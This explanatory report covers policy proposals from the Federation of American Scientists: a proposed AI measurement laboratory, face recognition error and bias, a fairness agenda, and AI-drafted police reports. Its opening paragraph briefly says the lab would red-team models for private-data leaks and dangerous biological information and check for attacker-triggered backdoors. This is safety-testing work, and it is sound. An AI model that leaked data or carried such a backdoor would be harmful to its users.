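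The second recommendation covered NAIL's research, which would include developing tests that let officials compare models and predict how they will perform on real tasks. These tests would form the basis for standards. NAIL would also look for ways to make models leak private data or give dangerous biological information, check for backdoors that an attacker could trigger, and advise on export controls. FAS wanted a mixture of slow, fundamental research and rapid work, such as checking a new foreign model for security problems soon after its release. The fundamental research would help attract good scientists as well as improve the tests. Most of the work would not need classified information, though some staff might need security clearances.

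In its third recommendation, FAS asked for a budget to match the work and described two possible sizes. The smaller version, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could start sooner and show whether the idea worked, but could not cover everything the Action Plan expects of Commerce. The full NAIL could do all of that and take the lead on international standards. FAS gave no exact budget for the full version, but for comparison cited the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Department of Defense, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year.

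Neither version would try to build models as large as those of the leading companies, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Researchers can learn a great deal by experimenting on models that others have trained, which costs millions of dollars a year in computing. They could also train small models.

The Software Engineering Institute's budget works out at about $186,000 per employee, which has to cover offices and equipment as well as pay. This suggests that NAIL would still find it hard to compete on salary. FAS relied partly on NAIL's ability to offer researchers the freedom they would have at a university. It argued that many senior researchers in industry can't choose their own problems or publish freely, and that some have sought university posts at much lower salaries. The argument is plausible, but the proposal depends on how many people would make that choice, which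 FAS did not estimate.

The fourth recommendation was to make NAIL the technical centre of a larger system that would also include a stronger CAISI and a new charitable foundation for NIST. FAS presented these as complements, but they also compete for funding, since Congress may not pay for all of them.

### A larger CAISI, or a foundation for NIST

Expanding CAISI would be simpler than creating a separate laboratory, because it already exists and works on these problems. FAS objected that CAISI would remain subject to federal hiring rules and pay limits. But Congress can change those rules, and Stephenson had already suggested special hiring authority for CAISI in his own advice on cyberattacks. If Congress granted that authority and let CAISI pay much more, the case for a separate laboratory would be weaker.

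NAIL's success also seems to depend on strengthening CAISI, either beforehand or at the same time. The rules require the government to be able to judge an FFRDC's work, and FAS gave that task to CAISI. But experts at FAS's cybersecurity roundtable had worried that CAISI already had too few staff. If NAIL hired CAISI's best people, Commerce could end up with better research but fewer officials able to judge it. The memo suggested that the two organisations regularly exchange staff, but this would help only if CAISI had enough people to spare.

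FAS had proposed the foundation in *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, while Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, and repeated the idea in the March 2025 comment. Congress would create an independent charity to raise private money for NIST's work, as it did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 1992. The charity could quickly pay for fellowships, prizes or tests of a new AI model. The CDC Foundation has raised $2.2 billion since 1995 for about 1,400 programmes.

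But that total is spread over almost three decades and averages less per year than the Software Engineering Institute's budget. Donors can also change their minds, which makes a foundation a poor way to pay for a permanent research staff. FAS concluded in the NAIL memo that a foundation could not provide sustained technical work on the scale Commerce needs.

A foundation would also bring conflicts of interest. FAS cited allegations that the National Football League had tried to influence which researchers were chosen for a brain disease study it was funding through the National Institutes of Health's foundation. Coca-Cola had given the CDC Foundation money for research on obesity and diet. FAS proposed that donors to a NIST foundation should have no say over projects and no right to remain anonymous. Even with those rules, people might reasonably doubt a safety test paid for by the company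 whose model was being tested. A publicly funded FFRDC would largely avoid this problem.

### The weaknesses of FFRDCs

FAS acknowledged that FFRDCs have difficulties. The Department of Energy increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and critics then complained of micromanagement and lost flexibility. NAIL would face the same tension between oversight and flexibility, since its main advantage over CAISI is its freedom from government routine. Other critics have said that agencies renew contracts with too little transparency or thought about alternatives, and that laboratories drift into work beyond their original purpose. A five-year limit on the agreement does not solve these problems if renewal becomes automatic.

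Commerce would also have to show that it needs another laboratory. It already sponsors the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which the non-profit MITRE runs, and many other FFRDCs work on AI. FAS replied that the existing centres have different purposes. The Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence, the cybersecurity centre does not evaluate models in general, and Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly use AI to help with scientific research. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that Commerce couldn't pay one of them to do the extra work. FAS also suggested that a non-profit specialising in AI measurement might run NAIL. Commerce could give such a group an ordinary contract in the meantime, though without the long-term commitment FAS considered important.

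FAS said recent FFRDCs had taken about 18 months to establish after the first announcement, and called this a significant length of time in AI. Its examples are not very recent. Commerce first gave notice of the cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the final contract 17 months later. The Department of Homeland Security announced one of its centres in April 2008 and chose MITRE to run it in 2009. At that pace, a laboratory announced by Commerce on the day of the memo would open in about August 2027. The smaller version of NAIL would let researchers start sooner, but until they did, Commerce would need CAISI to do the urgent testing.

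Congress was already considering how to carry out the Action Plan when FAS made its proposal. In the charter for a January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) asked what further legislation would complement the plan. It is unclear whether Commerce or Congress has since acted on the NAIL memo. If Commerce decided to go ahead, the required notices would make that public well before the laboratory opened.

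## What did his work say about fairness and public trust in AI?

In May and June 2026, around the time Stephenson left, FAS published two projects on AI systems that treat some people worse than others. The subject was close to the civil rights part of his Senate work. In both projects, FAS argued that better technology would not solve the problem soon and that governments should also control how people use these systems.

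FAS released the first, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, on 6 May. It appears on the FAS pages of Stephenson and David W. Jacobs, a computer vision professor at the University of Maryland who had been a visiting scholar at FAS. The acknowledgements thank Langevin and Siegel Singh for comments, so Jacobs and Stephenson probably wrote it. The paper focuses on when the software makes mistakes and whose faces it gets wrong, and doesn't address privacy or mass surveillance.

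### How a face search goes wrong

Face recognition software is used for verification and identification. Verification, or one-to-one matching, tests whether two photos show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares one photo with a gallery, such as a police force's mugshots. In both cases the software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a cutoff. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false matches between strangers but misses more true matches, much as a stricter threshold did in Stephenson's damage maps.

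Identification is harder because every photo in the gallery is another chance for a false match. Suppose a system wrongly matches strangers once in every million comparisons. This would almost never happen at a border gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, but a search of ten million photos would return about ten strangers on average. If f is the false match rate and N is the number of photos, the expected number of false matches is N × f, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N. At that rate, the chance is about 10% with 100,000 photos and close to 100% with ten million.

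The best systems can use much stricter cutoffs than this. In the NIST results that FAS used, the leading system searched 1.6 million mugshots and returned a false match in about one search in 300, or roughly one per 500 million comparisons. It missed a true match about one time in 2,000. The error rate on this task fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025.

But mugshots are good photos of people facing a camera. When the test compared kiosk photos against a gallery of visa photos, the system that did best on mugshots missed about one true match in 30. Security camera photos are often much worse than kiosk photos.

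Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assaulting a security guard after a face recognition search using a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no good corroborating evidence and steered the guard towards identifying him, which they later admitted was improper. He spent 17 months in jail, and it took two years to clear his name. By March 2026, FAS had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, mostly of Black people. FAS gives no national total of searches or arrests for comparison, but New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it.

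The pharmacy chain Rite Aid made these mistakes too when it used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot alleged shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods that were disproportionately non-white. Its gallery contained poor-quality photos, and the company did not test the system's accuracy or properly train its staff. False matches led employees to follow customers, throw some out and search an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

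### Who gets the false matches

FAS uses "bias" to mean that a system makes more errors on some groups than on others. In NIST's tests, the rate of missed matches varies fairly little between groups, but the rate of false matches varies a great deal. The best system in March 2025 wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. Across the top ten systems, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

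These ratios are less exact than they look, because small groups give noisy estimates and dividing one noisy estimate by another gives an even noisier result. NIST also uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and cameras and lighting vary between countries. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told FAS that in practice his company finds a difference of only about 1.5 times between racial groups, but FAS gives no data to support that figure.

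Whether the ratio is the right measure may also depend on how the technology is used. If two groups' error rates fall from 2% and 4% to 1% and 2%, the gap between them halves, but the second group's rate is still twice the first's. For unlocking a phone, the remaining gap may hardly matter. FAS argues that the ratio still matters for criminal investigations, because a gap measured on good photos may persist or grow on bad ones, where errors are common.

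### Why better training data is not enough

An obvious cause is that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups. One influential early dataset, built from news photos, was 77.5% men. Algorithms from Western developers have done better on white faces than on East Asian ones, and algorithms from East Asia have done the reverse. More balanced data therefore helps, but FAS gives several reasons why it won't remove the gaps soon:

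- Training sets can contain millions of photos from the internet, which makes it hard to know who is in them.
- Equal numbers don't guarantee equal photos. One dataset had the same number of images for four racial groups, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame.
- Race has no clear boundaries, so nobody can say exactly what a balanced dataset would contain.
- Some experiments found unequal performance even after balancing the data. Hairstyles, beards and lighting that suits lighter skin may all contribute.

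If one group is over-represented in a gallery of mugshots, its members will get more false matches, even from software that treats every pair of faces equally.

FAS also compared the ratios over time for eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced the gaps for region, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps had grown, and the other companies' results were mixed. This supports FAS's modest claim that the gaps will not disappear soon, but it also suggests that a company can shrink them if it tries.

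### Why a human check is not enough

FAS disagrees with the view that requiring a person to confirm each facial recognition match would deal with most of the danger, because the software tends to fail on hard cases, which people find hard too. People are also worse at recognising faces of other races, so the checker may share the software's bias. Modern systems are often more accurate than a typical person, and in some studies adding human judgement made the result worse.

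The arrests support this. Police in New York treated Trevis Williams as a suspect after a search, and the victim then picked him out of a photo line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described. The software had chosen him because he resembled the culprit, and a witness might well make the same mistake for the same reason, so the line-up did not independently confirm the match.

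### The security industry's reply

The Security Industry Association, in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), argues that the accuracy of leading systems no longer differs much between demographic groups. The trade body updated its argument in July 2026 with NIST results from June. Each of the top 100 algorithms was more than 99.5% accurate for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Among the top 60, accuracy for the best and worst of those groups ranged only from 99.7% to 99.8%, and it was usually lowest for white men.

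These figures are compatible with FAS's because they measure a different error. They show how often the software recognises two photos of the same person when the cutoff allows about one false match per million comparisons. FAS also found only small differences between groups on that measure. The large gaps are in false matches, which can put the wrong person in jail. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* helps reconcile the two accounts by reporting that the false match rate is often over 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best, yet the absolute differences are often under 1%. Differences that small may be tolerable at a passport gate, but in a search of a million photos, a false match rate of 0.01% would wrongly match about a hundred people.

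The association has a stronger argument about the data. NIST measures these gaps with visa photos, and if one person applies under two names, a correct match counts as a false one. NIST dropped its Somali data for this reason. Similar fraud elsewhere could inflate the West African figures, but it would explain the gap between men and women only if women used false names much more often. *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (Baker, 2022) attributes the disparities largely to a couple of technical issues. If so, developers had not fixed those issues everywhere by September 2026, when *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the differences remained.

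FAS only partly answers the industry with its point about poor photos. There is no large collection of surveillance images with known identities and demographic details, so nobody knows how big the demographic gaps are in the searches that matter most. FAS cites some evidence that the gaps widen as the task gets harder, but much of its case here is extrapolation. The industry has the same problem, because its figures don't come from grainy security footage either.

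A better answer comes from police practice. The association complains that a well-known test by the American Civil Liberties Union, which matched members of Congress to mugshots, may have had no genuine photos of them in the gallery, so any match had to be wrong. But police face the same situation whenever the culprit isn't in their database. Even a system with equal error rates would then sometimes give them an innocent person who looks like the culprit. This is a good case for strict rules on searches, though it would be just as good if the software had no bias.

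### What FAS wanted done about face recognition

FAS recommended more research on realistic images, and tools that warn users when a photo is too poor for a reliable match. It wanted governments to use their buying power to make companies take part in NIST's tests, which are voluntary, and publish the results. Companies could also describe their training data without releasing the photos.

Most of its suggestions concerned use. For police, they included:

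- letting only trained staff run searches, for permitted purposes, with a supervisor's approval in high-stakes cases;
- setting minimum standards for photo quality and similarity scores;
- treating a match as a lead that needs other evidence, and never as proof;
- recording every search, auditing the results and publishing totals, including known errors;
- disclosing when face recognition contributed to an arrest or charge, with courts able to exclude evidence if police broke the rules.

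FAS wanted businesses to test facial recognition for accuracy and bias before using it on customers, train staff, and track false matches. The FTC acted against Rite Aid only after the harm had occurred, whereas clear rules could have applied from the start.

FAS said that in riskier settings governments should consider requiring a warrant, limiting searches to serious crimes or banning them altogether. Montana and Utah already require warrants, Maryland limits searches to specified serious crimes and requires police to tell the defence, and San Francisco and Boston have banned police use. Detroit police must find corroborating evidence before they put someone identified by the software in a line-up, which addresses the problem in the Trevis Williams case.

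New York already had many of the other safeguards when police arrested Williams. A specialist unit reviews photos and matches, and the rules call a match an "investigative lead only". This suggests that the penalties for ignoring a rule matter as much as the rule. The photo standard is also hard to write. Singal (2026) reported in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that tests by NIST and others show low image quality scores don't always predict matching failures, so a fixed minimum score could block some searches that would have worked.

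### The SOURCE CODE agenda

The second project covered AI much more broadly. FAS ran it as a "policy sprint", a short, intensive effort to turn experts' ideas into proposals. The Kapor Foundation, a charity concerned with equity in technology, supported the work. FAS invited outsiders to submit brief ideas for memos as part of a two-year initiative, according to its *Policy Sprint*. Seventeen advisers from universities, civil rights groups, think tanks and elsewhere helped choose the priorities and review the drafts.

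Stephenson's name is on the byline of the companion article, *Americans Would Trust AI More if Policies Ensuring Fairness Were Implemented* (2026), after Langevin and Siegel Singh and before Jacobs. FAS also lists the framing essay, *SOURCE CODE: A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI*, on his page and on Jacobs's. He did not write any of the ten memos, which came from outside experts:

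- Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari on how states should buy AI;
- Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch on how state leaders should decide whether to use it at all;
- J.B. Branch on safeguards when schools buy it;
- Anna Lenhart on a federal pilot to represent the people AI systems make decisions about, inspired by the Food and Drug Administration;
- Y. Tony Yang on checking AI in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes;
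- Wilneida Negrón on software that sets workers' pay and shifts;
- Ziwei Qi, Tatiana Lin and Ayokunle Olagoke on including rural communities, starting with Kansas;
- Liza Paudel on enforceable agreements between data centre developers and local communities;
- Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman on using settlements with large technology companies to pay for "digital resilience funds";
- Jon Peha on police reports written with AI.

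FAS groups these under four "levers": government use of AI, public engagement, rules for particular sectors, and remedies for people who suffer harm.

The essay's central argument is that fairness rules build public trust. FAS uses "trust" to mean how far people believe that systems and institutions work reliably, answer for what they do and respond when someone is harmed. Fairness concerns whether a system distributes benefits and burdens in a way that people can justify in that setting. FAS argues that people will not trust AI if they think it distributes loans, medical care or jobs unfairly, and that without trust the public will not get AI's benefits. It says general promises won't help, so governments need specific procedures that people can see and use. FAS had also warned in its response to the AI Action Plan that distrust could slow adoption.

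Definitions of fairness can conflict. FAS gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will commit another crime. By one measure, its scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but it labelled Black defendants high-risk twice as often. An invented example shows how this kind of conflict arises. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 40 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 16 in the second, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, 75% of flags are correct and the tool catches 60% of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and FAS thinks the answer depends on the setting.

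Rules can also fail in practice. California passed a law requiring an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies, and the first inventory wrongly reported none, largely because officials had relied on email surveys of the agencies. New York's Local Law 144 required bias audits of hiring software, but many employers had never collected the demographic data an auditor would need.

These examples make FAS's case for practical detail convincing. They give less support to the claim in the companion article's title, since neither text gives an example of a fairness policy that measurably raised public trust. FAS cites a June 2025 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but people may be concerned for reasons that fairness rules would do little to address, such as losing their jobs to it. The rules might still be worth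 having because they prevent harm, whether or not they increase trust in AI.

### Police reports written with AI

Peha's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026) is one of the ten proposals listed on FAS's *Source Code* (2026) page. Several companies sell software that drafts police reports from an officer's notes, a spoken interview or body camera recordings. The officer then corrects the draft and signs it. Some vendors claim this cuts writing time by 80% to 90%, but the most rigorous study so far found that it saved no time.

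Errors in a police report can affect whether prosecutors charge someone. Peha led a project at Carnegie Mellon University that tested three kinds of AI at writing these reports. In one assault case, the notes recorded that the victim had not gone to a medical facility and gave no reason, but the AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. When the researchers gave experienced officers reports with planted errors, the officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. Peha cautions that this was a university exercise and nobody had trained the officers to edit AI's writing. Still, as with face recognition, human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer can't spot the mistakes.

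The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and about three quarters have fewer than 25 officers. They can't each run experiments like these. Peha therefore wants the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, to fund work on how to test the products, train officers to edit drafts and measure the real savings. The institute would then assess each new product and send the results to every agency, much as NIST does for face recognition software. One idea for quality control is to slip artificial errors into drafts and see whether officers catch them. Peha also wants each agency to write its own plan before adopting the technology and to avoid systems that train on the information officers enter.

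Peha leaves the decision to local agencies and tries to inform it, which suits a technology whose benefits and risks are both uncertain. But the research would take time, and some departments already use these tools. States can require disclosure sooner. California passed a law in October 2025 that requires police to label reports written with AI's help and keep an audit trail, according to the Kiowa County Press, a Colorado newspaper. Utah already required disclosure. With a label, a defence lawyer would at least know to compare the report with the video.
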